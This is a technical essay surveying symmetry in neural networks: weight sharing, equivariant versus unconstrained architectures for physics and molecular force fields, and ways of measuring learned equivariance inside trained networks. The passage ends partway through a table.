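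*The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives a proof that graph networks with the best choice of weights distinguish nodes exactly as well as colour refinement does. For graphs up to any fixed size, one network that repeats the same layer can match every round of colour refinement. The construction needs a sum that differs for every different collection of neighbours, and a particular trained network may distinguish fewer nodes than colour refinement does.

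In the earlier example of twelve diners at three round tables, everybody gets the same colour. A graph network whose only input is who sits next to whom must therefore give them all the same probability of smoking, whatever the size of their table, which is the same mistake belief propagation makes. The shared weights impose a symmetry between diners at tables of different sizes that the seating plan doesn't have.

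Giving every node a unique label removes this limit, but then the network no longer has to treat similar nodes alike. Another remedy attaches numbers to groups of *k* nodes instead of single nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that this distinguishes more graphs, but the computation required grows as nᵏ. A graph with 1,000 nodes has a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples.

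### What a transformer has from the start

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers let tokens exchange information. Three shared matrices turn each token's numbers into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. In the standard formula, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, set out, the output for token *i* is a weighted average of the values:

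yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where *d* is the length of the keys. Both sums run over all tokens, so their order doesn't matter. If we reorder the tokens, the outputs change places in the same way and are otherwise identical. The other layers apply one function to each token separately, so they keep this property. Without information about positions, a transformer is therefore permutation equivariant over tokens. It resembles a graph network in which every token is a neighbour of every other.

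Such a transformer could not use word order. The token "Alice" would have the same output in "Alice admires Bob" as in "Bob admires Alice". Designers therefore add position information. Most language models also let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This breaks the symmetry even without explicit positions, because the first token can attend only to itself.

This symmetry applies to positions in the text, not to the people it describes. Swapping the names Alice and Bob throughout a story replaces some tokens with others, and each name has its own learned embedding, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that the answers will swap too. Every token does share the same weights, so any computation the matrices can perform on a word at one position can also be performed at another.

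### How many examples sharing saves

A fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every input, can compute the same function as a convolutional one if its weights are set to match. Any advantage of convolution must therefore come from how training sets the weights. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) build their proofs on this observation.

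If we train a fully connected network by ordinary gradient descent from random Gaussian weights, rotating all the training and test inputs together does not change the distribution of its predictions. When the inputs are images, training therefore cannot use the fact that each input number is a separate pixel.

Suppose an image has *d* pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. After fewer than *d*/2 examples, the non-zero pixel of a new image is in a position not seen in training at least half the time. The new image is then perpendicular to every training image. Because of the rotation symmetry, the network's prediction has the same distribution for both signs, so it is wrong half the time on these images and at least a quarter of the time overall. A network that sums the pixels with one shared weight could learn the task from a single example.

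In the main result, the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the first half or the second has the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows as *d*², while a suitable convolutional network needs only a fixed number. Because of the rotation symmetry, a fully connected network that learns this task could learn every rotated version equally well. The number of clearly different versions grows exponentially with *d*², and each label provides at most one bit for choosing among them. The convolutional network has only a few numbers left to learn because its design fits the task.

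Some popular training methods, such as Adam, adjust each weight at its own rate and don't have the rotation symmetry. They still treat all pixels alike, which is enough to prove a weaker result for the task of deciding whether two white pixels on a black ring are adjacent or have one pixel between them. With 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network trained this way needs at least 100 examples to bring its expected error down to 25%. A convolutional network that fits just five examples classifies every case correctly with probability at least 7/8.

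These comparisons don't show how much of the benefit comes from sharing, because convolutional networks are also local, meaning that each unit takes input from only a small part of the image. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separate the two effects by adding a locally connected network, which has the same small windows but different weights in each. Their images consist of *k* patches with *d* numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains either a fixed pattern or its negative, noise is added to every patch, and the task is to tell the pattern from its negative.

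| Network | Examples needed, up to constants and logarithms | For k = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | At least k²d | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | At least kd, at most k(k + d) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | At most k + d | 200 |

The locally connected network has to learn the pattern separately for each of the *k* patches, and only one image in *k* helps with any given patch. The fully connected network must also learn where the patches are. The numbers in the last column leave out unknown constants, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. The upper bounds depend on a specially designed two-step training procedure.

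Weight sharing helps here because the pattern can appear in different positions. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) studies a task in which the label instead depends on a few neighbouring inputs at one fixed position. A locally connected network can learn this task about as well as a convolutional one, so weight sharing brings no benefit.

Even when the symmetry is exactly right, the saving depends on the data. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) trains a network with a shared filter and one with a separate filter at each position to reproduce the outputs of a fixed convolutional network with *P* positions, using each example once. In the limit of many features per position, if the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, the two networks follow the same learning curve, but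 the one with the shared filter learns exactly *P* times faster. This is because each example contributes *P* terms to the shared filter's update but only one to each separate filter's.

In real images, neighbouring positions are usually correlated, so a shared filter's errors at different positions add up instead of partly cancelling. Mori and Weber derive formulas for the error that remains after long training with noisy labels and a small learning rate. With six positions, a correlation of 0.5, target weights of unit size and the same learning rate for both networks, this error is about 3.2 times as large with sharing as without. When they tuned the rate separately for each network, the one without sharing was better after short training and the one with sharing was better after long training.

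A general theorem gives the size of the saving for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs and, unlike a neural network, doesn't learn features. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) shows that building in a finite group of symmetries has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group. For all reorderings of ten objects, this factor is 3,628,800. Getting the full factor may require a lot of data. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) finds that, for invariant kernels, the saving approaches the size of the group only as the number of examples grows.

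Needing fewer examples doesn't prove that a network has shared weights. Mori and Weber describe work by Waber and colleagues from 2026 in which data augmentation, like weight sharing, reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of patches. Weight sharing can also help without respecting any symmetry. In *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, Behboodi and Cesa (2024) prove bounds on the gap between training error and test error, and the bounds for some sharing schemes that are not equivariant are similar to those for equivariant networks. A small gap doesn't guarantee good predictions, because a network that shares weights in the wrong places may have large errors in both training and testing.

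### Repeated work and merged nodes

Sharing weights in these networks gives them a shared representation, but they still do the work for every token or node. Suppose a Deep Sets network receives a group of 400 smokers and 600 non-smokers, and knows nothing else about them. It applies φ a thousand times, although there are only two different results. A lifted program would apply φ twice and compute

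400 φ(smoker) + 600 φ(non-smoker)

A graph network updates every node in every round, and a transformer calculates a separate attention weight for every pair of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, each attention calculation produces a million weights, all from the same few matrices.

Lifted relational neural networks, which Gustav Šourek and colleagues introduced in 2015, are an especially clear example of sharing weights without sharing computation. The model is a list of weighted rules, such as "x is at risk if x has a friend who smokes". For each example, such as a town, a program fills in the actual people and builds a network with one node for each statement about them. If Alice's friends are Bob and Carol, the node for Alice's risk has an input from each, and both connections use the rule's single weight. Another town's network has a different shape but the same weights, and training adjusts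 each weight using its copies in all the towns. Despite the word "lifted" in the name, each network is a ground model.

Šourek, Železný and Kuželka later used lifting to compress networks of this kind. If Bob and Carol both smoke and nothing distinguishes them, their nodes apply the same weights to the same inputs and always have the same value. A program can merge the two nodes and count the result twice. It can then work upwards from the inputs, merging later nodes whose inputs have become identical. The compressed network gives exactly the same outputs with less computation, just as lifted belief propagation saves computation by computing one message per group.

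For a graph network, colour refinement shows in advance which nodes can be merged. In the smokers model with evidence about Alice, a suitable network could do the calculation once for each of the seven groups that colour passing finds. This saving disappears if every person has slightly different features, even though the weights are still shared. Merging likewise saves little in an ordinary transformer, because two copies of a word have different positions and different words before them, so they usually have different activations after the first layer.

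## Experiments comparing built-in with learned symmetry

The theorems on sample savings describe simplified tasks and training methods. A network that starts without a symmetry can still learn it from data, so building it in might stop helping once data and computing power are plentiful. Most of the careful experiments on this question use physics problems, where the symmetries are exact. If we rotate a molecule, for example, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it.

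### Predicting collisions

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025) trained two transformers to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. A simulator produced 400,000 scenes with 3 to 10 objects each. The objects' surfaces are made of triangles, on average about 5,500 per scene, and each triangle is one token. Each transformer receives the triangles at two moments and predicts where they will be at a third.

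The physics doesn't depend on the scene's position or orientation, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene. A standard transformer receives the positions as ordinary numbers and has to learn this. The other network, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, stores points, directions and rotations in a form that transforms along with the scene. Its layers preserve this form, so it is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections from the start. Brehmer and colleagues otherwise kept the two designs similar. Both networks restrict half of their attention heads to connecting triangles within the same object, and move each object as a rigid whole.

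Neither network uses information about token order, so both are also equivariant to reordering the tokens. The experiment compares built-in with learned geometry, but it does not test whether a network could learn that objects are interchangeable.

To measure data efficiency, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the amount of computation and varied the dataset from 2 million to 200 billion tokens. On small datasets, where training repeats the same examples thousands of times, the equivariant network had a much lower error than the standard transformer. But the standard transformer did as well when every pass used newly shifted and rotated copies of the scenes. On the largest dataset, where training used each example only once, this augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still had a lower error.

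They then varied the computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, with practically unlimited data. The equivariant network's error was about half the standard transformer's throughout, with no clear trend in the size of the advantage. According to the fitted curve, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

These figures are theoretical counts of operations. Networks with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because the code for the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Much of the advantage could therefore be lost in practice until someone writes faster code.

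### Four networks for molecules

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. Their networks predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom. The training set contains 34 million molecules with about 920 million atoms, and the main experiments train on each molecule once.

All four networks pass messages between nearby atoms, but they handle directions differently:

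- The unconstrained network receives the relative positions of atoms as plain numbers.
- EGNN attaches arrows to the atoms, and these arrows rotate with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change. Each message depends on four atoms at once.
- eSEN attaches higher-order tensors, which can describe more detailed directional patterns than an arrow can.

For each design, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks of several sizes and fitted the formula

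error ≈ A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of atoms in the training data. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the error falls as the network or the dataset grows. A third exponent describes how it falls with computation when *N* and *D* are in the best balance.

| Network | Data exponent β | Parameter exponent α | Compute exponent | Error left after ten times more data |
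|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 49% |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 41% |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 32% |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 18% |

The last column is calculated from the data exponent, assuming the network is large enough that only the amount of data limits accuracy. Under the same assumption, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 1,700 times as much data for the unconstrained network and 22 times as much for eSEN.

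If two networks have the same exponent, the ratio of their errors stays the same at every scale, as it roughly did for the colliding objects, but if the exponents differ, the ratio keeps growing. On the fitted compute curves, the unconstrained network's error is 2.4 times eSEN's at 10¹⁶ operations and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. The curves may not continue in the same way far beyond the sizes tested, since every network had to fit on a single graphics processor.

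Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding a term to the training objective that penalises errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This raised the data exponent from 0.31 to 0.40, lowered the parameter exponent from 0.28 to 0.25, and hardly changed the compute exponent. Each training step took six times as much computation, so the error for a given amount of computation was about a quarter higher than without the added term.

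Another remedy, which needs no training, is to rotate a molecule in many ways, run the network on each copy, rotate the predicted forces back and average them. This made the predictions almost symmetric but reduced the error only slightly, and using more than about 32 rotations helped little. This suggests that inconsistency between orientations did not cause most of the unconstrained network's error, since averaging should have removed that part.

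The other networks also suggest that something besides symmetry matters. EGNN and eSEN both respect rotations by design, but their data exponents (0.39 and 0.75) differ more than those of EGNN and the unconstrained network. Raising the highest tensor order in eSEN from 2 to 4 improved its compute exponent from 0.35 to 0.40, although both versions have the same symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that equivariance matters more at larger scales. I think their results support the narrower claim that richer geometric features scale better and that equivariant designs are a good way to provide them.

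### Unconstrained networks that keep up

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, reached almost the opposite conclusion for the same kind of task. Their network, PET, also predicts energies and forces but must learn rotation symmetry from data. The largest version has 730 million parameters and was trained on three large materials datasets.

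On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925 on the main measure of classification quality. PET had a lower error on a measure based on crystal vibrations, 0.119 against 0.170. Bigi and colleagues also trained a smaller version of PET on organic molecules. This version had a lower energy error than eSEN in all seven groups of test molecules and a lower force error in five. PET also offered a better balance of speed and accuracy than the equivariant networks they timed.

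PET's symmetry is only approximate, which can change the outcome of a simulation. In one arrangement of titanium atoms, the forces cancel exactly by symmetry. An equivariant network therefore leaves the atoms where they are, even though the arrangement is unstable at low temperature. With PET, small errors keep the forces from cancelling exactly, and the atoms move to a more stable arrangement. The error helps here, but it could also cause mistakes in software that classifies crystals by their exact symmetry. Bigi and colleagues recommend looser tolerances or averaging over rotations in such cases.

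AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, also moved away from strict equivariance. AlphaFold 2 placed the parts of a protein with a module designed to be equivariant to rotations and translations. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures, so they used an unconstrained network and data augmentation instead. AlphaFold 3 also generates structures by a different method and covers many more kinds of molecules, so its success doesn't show what effect dropping the constraint had.

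### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of unconstrained network, because these networks vary widely in performance. eSEN easily beat the one that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used, but PET roughly matched eSEN. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's network, each message depends on just two atoms. PET runs a transformer over all the connections around an atom, so a single layer can combine the positions of many neighbours. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer that connects every atom to every other, and it barely learned.

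PET's results are less controlled because Bigi and colleagues compared it with published models that differ from it in size and training. The eSEN networks in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments had at most about 4 million parameters. Nobody has yet trained PET and eSEN on the same data at a range of sizes, which would show whether their exponents differ.

Bigi and colleagues trained PET on the organic molecules for three times as many epochs (passes through the data) as eSEN's developers had used. They estimate that the total computation was about the same, because each pass took less computation. The extra passes explain less than one might expect, because repetition did not help the unconstrained network of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh catch up with eSEN. They trained it on 1% of their data for 100 epochs. Without augmentation it eventually overfitted. With augmentation it improved at the same rate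 as on fresh data, with a compute exponent of 0.14, compared with 0.38 for eSEN in this test.

The two scaling studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Brehmer and colleagues fitted the same formula to their transformers, and the exponents for the amount of training data are 0.38 without built-in symmetry and 0.73 with it, close to the 0.31 and 0.75 for molecules. The parameter exponents go in opposite directions. For colliding objects, the standard transformer has 0.91 and the equivariant one 0.35, while for molecules the unconstrained network has 0.28 and eSEN 0.82. When data and parameters grow in the best proportion, the compute exponent is

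αβ/(α + β)

which comes to 0.27 and 0.24 for the colliding objects. The standard transformer's stronger gains from extra parameters cancel its weaker gains from extra data. Brehmer and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Their equivariant network can express free fall with very few parameters, but detecting collisions precisely takes many more.

Hardware time also matters, but accounting for it doesn't reverse the result for molecules. eSEN performs about 32 times as many operations per parameter as the unconstrained network, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured hours on identical processors. The exponents were 0.45 for eSEN and 0.21 for the unconstrained network.

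A constraint can also make training harder without excluding any good solution. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) add unconstrained terms to each equivariant layer and let training adjust their weights. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these weights shrink to zero if the data are fully symmetric. In a test on recognising randomly rotated 3D shapes, accuracy rose from 68% for the ordinary equivariant network to 80% with the extra terms. If the terms vanish, the final network obeys the same constraint as the ordinary one, so the improvement must come from the path training took. This could explain why some unconstrained networks outperform equivariant ones even on perfectly symmetric tasks.

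Finally, whether an equivariant or an unconstrained network does better depends on whether the test contains unfamiliar orientations. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained small world models on a limited range of orientations. When two objects influenced each other's rotation, the unconstrained network had a relative error of 0.07 within that range, compared with 0.30 for the equivariant one. A relative error of 1 is no better than predicting no change. At new orientations, the unconstrained network's error grew about twelvefold, while the equivariant network's stayed the same.

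Wang proves that the error of an exactly equivariant model must stay the same in this setting, because rotating the whole problem rotates the prediction and the correct answer together. The proof does not establish how large the error is, and an inaccurate equivariant model is equally inaccurate in every direction. In related tests, training the unconstrained network on augmented examples from the full range of rotations reduced the growth in error to between 6% and 46%. A benchmark that already contains molecules in all orientations would hardly reveal this difference.

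### More objects than in training

None of the experiments above compares a network that has to learn permutation symmetry with one that has it built in. Bigi and colleagues give a rough argument for why designers almost always build it in, based on an estimate of how many transformed copies of an example would cover a symmetry finely enough. For rotations of an atom's surroundings, about 20,000 copies are enough, and a large dataset already contains many similar surroundings in different orientations. But an atom's 30 neighbours can be ordered in 30! ways, or about 3 × 10³².

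This probably overstates the difficulty. Any reordering is a series of swaps, and 30 neighbours have only 435 possible swaps. If no swap changed the network's output on any input, none of the 30! reorderings would either. The network would still have to learn this for every kind of input, but it wouldn't need to be trained on every order separately.

Dynamics models with one slot per object offer a more direct test of interchangeable objects. The survey *World Models* describes these models as splitting a scene's state into slots, each a list of numbers for one entity. If the same network updates every slot, the model can accept more objects than it saw in training. If the model considers every pair of objects, the computation grows with the square of the number of objects.

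The few published tests with additional objects are encouraging but small. *TextOCVP* (2025) predicts video from a first image and a written instruction. After training on scenes with six objects, it followed instructions correctly in scenes with eight when its developers simply added slots, while a comparison model that represents the scene as a whole failed. The evidence is example videos, without a measured error for each number of objects. The world model in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also passed a test on the number of objects. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) report in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* that this test covered three to eight objects and tasks such as pushing and toggling, but no stacking or other precise placement.

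*EC-Diffuser* (2024), a model that generates actions to control a robot, learned from scenes with three cubes and could move up to six cubes to their goals.

Sharing a network between slots doesn't guarantee that it will work with more objects than it was trained on. Suppose a slot uses attention to find the one object it is about to hit, and that object's score is 3 higher than every other object's. With three objects, it gets 91% of the attention, but with thirty objects and the same scores it gets only 41%. Adding up the messages instead of averaging them causes a different problem, because the totals can grow beyond their range in training. Mattes and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds failures of this kind in networks that pool over all objects, and other work showing that networks can generalise when the local structure in their input doesn't change with the number of objects.

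Their own robot controller uses this. It handles one object at a time and summarises the others by the minimum of certain scores, so a cube five centimetres away has the same effect in a scene of three cubes as in one of thirty. After training with at most nine cubes, the controller worked with up to thirty. *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators* (2025) reports the same pattern on a larger scale in a physics simulator. After learning how grains of one material move, its graph network could predict a larger region with more grains, but it failed when the grains had a different friction and cohesion.

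Wang used objects that don't interact to separate the benefit of shared slots from that of rotation symmetry. When the objects moved to new places, the error of a model with one network for the whole scene grew 4.7-fold, while the errors of two models with shared slots did not increase. When the objects turned to new orientations, the error of the slot model without rotation symmetry grew 17-fold. Shared slots let a model apply what it learned from one object to another, but they don't let it predict how a rotated object behaves.

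Slots may also get credit for gains that come from other parts of a system. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compared a slot-based world model with two whole-scene models in planning tasks. The slot model was the most robust to changes in the objects' appearance, but a whole-scene model called DINO-WM was nearly as robust. Both use image features from networks pretrained on large image collections. The other whole-scene model learned its features from scratch and did much worse. The paper leaves tests with more objects to future work. *GOLeWM* (2026) and *PIM* (2026), two other recent object-based models, also leave open how performance changes with more objects.

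### Learning convolutions from scratch

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), Behnam Neyshabur tested whether a fully connected network could discover the structure of a convolutional one, using a training method that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The surviving connections were mostly local, and accuracy on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset reached about 85%, a record for fully connected networks at the time. However, a convolution also uses the same weights at every position, which local connections alone do not guarantee.

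In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt trained fully connected networks to tell apart simple artificial images whose statistics were the same at every position. Many neurons came to respond to small patches, which together covered the whole image. This happened only when the images had sharp local features such as edges, and not when they had the same correlations between pixels but lacked those features. Each neuron still learned its own copy of the filter, which a convolutional network would share across positions.

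Accuracy measurements alone could not have revealed these filters. A standard transformer that matches an equivariant one after training with augmentation may have learned one mechanism for all directions or several that each cover a range of angles. Averaging any network's outputs over rotated copies of its input makes them more symmetric without changing its weights. A high error doesn't rule out shared structure either, since a network can apply the same inaccurate rule to every object.

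*Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (2024) examines the internal representations of models with and without slots, trained on five datasets of interacting objects. After training, the experimenters changed one object in a scene and tested whether a linear classifier could identify the changed object from the network's internal state. In the models without slots, the representations of different objects overlapped but were still compositional.

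## Measuring symmetry inside networks that were not built to have it

Researchers test whether a network has one mechanism for all angles or a separate one for each by transforming the input and recording what changes inside the network.

### Rotated copies in an image network

The ten curve detectors that Olah and colleagues described in InceptionV1 are a clear case of separate mechanisms. Each detector responds to curves at one angle. If we gradually rotate an image that activates one of them, the others respond in turn. Other families contain circle detectors of different sizes, colour detectors for different hues, and mirrored pairs of dog-snout detectors. Some families have missing members.

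The connections between the detectors follow the same pattern. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has approximately the same equal weights as a network with built-in rotation symmetry, although nothing required it to. Curve detectors in one layer excite detectors for the same orientation in the next layer and inhibit those for the opposite orientation, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates with the curve.

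The network's behaviour is roughly symmetric under rotation, but the network has a separate curve detector for each angle. Removing one detector would leave those for other angles intact, but it would make the network worse at curves of that angle everywhere in the image, because convolution uses the same detector at every position.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half of the neurons came in 16 rotated copies with shared weights. It developed similar detectors for curves, boundaries and fur. They had not tuned this network and its accuracy was very poor, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether sharing weights helps.

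In *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) prove that, for finite symmetry groups and losses such as the logistic loss, training on symmetric data generally keeps no function of the weights constant that training on arbitrary data would not. The exceptions are networks that start in a special state, such as being equivariant already. With squared error, symmetric data do leave a trace in the weights of some simple kinds of network, in the form of extra conserved quantities. For most networks, though, we still have to measure what the network has learned, even when we know the data are symmetric.

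### Measures for whole networks

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measure equivariance automatically rather than searching for families of neurons by hand. They shift or rotate an image by a tiny amount, undo the transformation in the output, and calculate how fast the result changes as the transformation grows. For a perfectly equivariant network, this rate is zero. The chain rule of calculus splits the rate into a contribution from each layer, scaled by how much the later layers amplify or dampen it.

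"The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance" used the Lie derivative to measure equivariance in hundreds of trained image classifiers. Larger and more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant, whatever their design, and transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks. This is surprising because convolution is supposed to guarantee this symmetry.

The guarantee covers only shifts by whole pixels. A row of ten evenly spaced pixels records the same values for a wave with nine cycles as for a wave with one. If the nine-cycle wave moves right by 1% of the row's width, the one-cycle wave seen in the pixels moves left by 9%. This effect, known as aliasing, arises inside a network whenever a layer reduces the resolution. Activation functions also cause it, because they create waves too fine for the grid to represent. Gruver and colleagues traced much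 of the error in both kinds of network to such operations. Networks with the same weights at every position can therefore respect shifts less well than networks that learned to do so from data.

Symmetry is harder to measure in hidden layers, because we don't know how their activations should change when the input is transformed. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) instead test whether the activations for the original and transformed inputs determine each other, as equivariance requires. Data augmentation usually made the two sets of activations more consistent across the architectures and tasks they tried.

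Passing the basic version of this test is weak evidence of shared structure. A lookup table that gives every input its own arbitrary code also passes, because each code identifies its input, which determines the code of the transformed version. For large networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use a stricter test that an arbitrary table would normally fail. It compares the similarities among the activations before and after the transformation.

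### Rotations in a network for molecules and materials

PET, the unconstrained network that predicted energies and forces about as well as equivariant networks, learns rotation symmetry from randomly rotated training examples. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) trained PET for 2,000 epochs on varied molecules and materials and tracked the symmetry through its layers.

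Their equivariance error measures how much the predictions disagree between orientations. They rotate a structure in many ways, run the network on each version, and rotate the predicted forces back. If the network were equivariant, all the results would be the same. The error *A* is their standard deviation:

A² = (average squared length) − (squared length of the average)

For example, if two orientations give the forces (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) after rotating back, the average squared length is 1.01 and the average force is (1, 0), so *A* is 0.1.

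The median ratio of this error to the total error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, which describes how strongly a material is being squeezed or stretched in each direction. PET predicted the forces and stress directly here, while many models calculate them from the energy. Independent parts of an error add up as squares, so if disagreement between orientations is 31% of the total error, it accounts for about 10% of the squared error. Removing it completely would reduce the error in the forces by only about 5%. This fits Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's finding that averaging over rotations helped their unconstrained network only slightly.

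A low equivariance error can also be trivial. At the start of training, PET's stress predictions were close to zero in every orientation and therefore almost perfectly symmetric. The equivariance error rose as the network began to make real predictions.

Domina and colleagues use another measure for hidden layers, which splits each feature into parts by symmetry type. For example, suppose a hidden number changes as 2 + cos θ as we turn a structure through an angle θ around an axis. Over a full turn, the constant part contributes 2² = 4 to the average square, and the part that rises and falls once per turn contributes 1/2. The feature is therefore 89% "order 0" and 11% "order 1". Rotations in three dimensions have corresponding types. Energy is order 0 because rotation doesn't change it, forces are order 1 because they rotate as vectors, and stress has parts of order 0 and order 2.

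PET's predictions were mostly order 0 before training and stayed that way for roughly the first 20 epochs, even for forces, which should be order 1. Then the force predictions suddenly switched to order 1, and components of the wrong symmetry type almost vanished from the energy predictions at the same time. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only around epoch 200.

The hidden layers never became as clean as the outputs. PET's inputs describe the distances (order 0) and directions (order 1) to neighbouring atoms. Later layers combine these into higher orders, and the last hidden layer still contains types that the output doesn't need, which the readout, a final linear step, filters out.

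A hidden layer that contains several types of directional information can still be perfectly equivariant. A set of separately stored, rotated detectors, like those in InceptionV1, can also contain several types. The measurements show that PET's behaviour is nearly symmetric and identify which types of directional information each layer holds, but they don't show whether the same weights are used for every orientation.

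They were still useful for repairs. Domina and colleagues refitted only the readout, with an added penalty on the equivariance error. This needs a single pass through the data with rotated copies and an ordinary least-squares calculation. Most outputs improved only modestly, a sign that the network had already learned most of the symmetry during training. For stress, which the network had learned late, the equivariance error fell by half while the total error rose by less than 1%.

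The measurements also suggested which tasks would be difficult for PET. Its features contained almost nothing that changes sign between a molecule and its mirror image. When Domina and colleagues trained it to predict a quantity that does, it made no progress for about 120 epochs, until features of this type appeared in the hidden layers and the error began to drop steeply. Such a quantity must be built from at least three arrows, which PET can combine only in its attention layers.

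The standard network could not learn a target of order 8 taken from the distribution of electrons in molecules. After 2,000 epochs, it still predicted only values near zero. Adding more detailed directional information to the input, up to order 4 or 8, solved the problem, but order 2 was not enough. The decomposition had correctly indicated that information was missing at the network's input, so it deserves more weight than a description made after the fact.

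### How a small transformer learns position, orientation and size

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a transformer small enough that they could look for the mechanism by which it represents symmetries. It has two blocks, one attention head per block and about 51,000 parameters, and it classifies shapes given as clouds of points in three dimensions. It treats the points as an unordered set because it receives no information about their order. It has to learn every other symmetry from transformed copies of the training shapes.

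Shifts and changes of size took the fewest copies to learn, and rotations took somewhat more. Combinations, such as rotating and shifting at once, were harder on a set of everyday objects. Transformations that change angles, such as shearing, were the hardest, and accuracy stayed lower even with many copies. This was also true for a set of shapes whose labels stay correct under any such distortion, such as one ring versus two linked rings, so wrong labels cannot explain the difficulty.

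Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks have difficulty with combinations of symmetries. The first is that a trained network is only approximately invariant to shifts and rotations, so the errors can add up when both are applied. A network that was exactly invariant to each would also be invariant to the combination. The second is that covering the combinations takes more examples. A rotation in three dimensions has three adjustable numbers, and so does a shift, so four settings of each number make 64 rotations but 4,096 combinations of a rotation and a shift. The third is that the mechanisms for different symmetries may compete for the same parts of the network. Adding attention heads did not help much, and individual heads did not specialize in different symmetries.

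The mechanism for rotation uses the attention scores. Leaving aside normalisation, the score between two points is

xᵢ · B xⱼ

where the matrix *B* combines the query and key weights. If *B* only multiplies everything by a constant, the score is proportional to the inner product of the points, which depends on their lengths and the angle between them. For the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) the inner product is 1. After a quarter turn they become (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and it is still 1. The weights don't need to have exactly this form, because attention depends only on the differences between the scores in a row. In networks trained with 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention patterns for new shapes hardly changed under rotation.

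The network ignores shifts by using relative coordinates. All the points attend mainly to one landmark point, and the attention layer's output has the opposite sign to the coordinates already in the network, so adding the two effectively subtracts the landmark. If the landmark is the point at 2, points at 2, 5 and 9 become 0, 3 and 7. Shifting everything by 10 moves the points to 12, 15 and 19, and subtracting the landmark, now at 12, gives 0, 3 and 7 again.

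Normalisation largely removes changes in the overall size of a token's numbers. It subtracts their average from each number and divides the results by the standard deviation, so both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The original numbers bypass this step through the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, but they have little effect because the attention output in the trained network is much larger.

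Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained reduced networks that contained only the parts a mechanism needs. Normalised attention alone could learn to ignore size. Reduced networks learned to classify the shapes regardless of position only when they had residual connections. These experiments confirm that the parts are enough, but the researchers did not intervene on the full network, which might contain other mechanisms as well.

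The most informative test used transformations outside the training range:

| Transformation | Training | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
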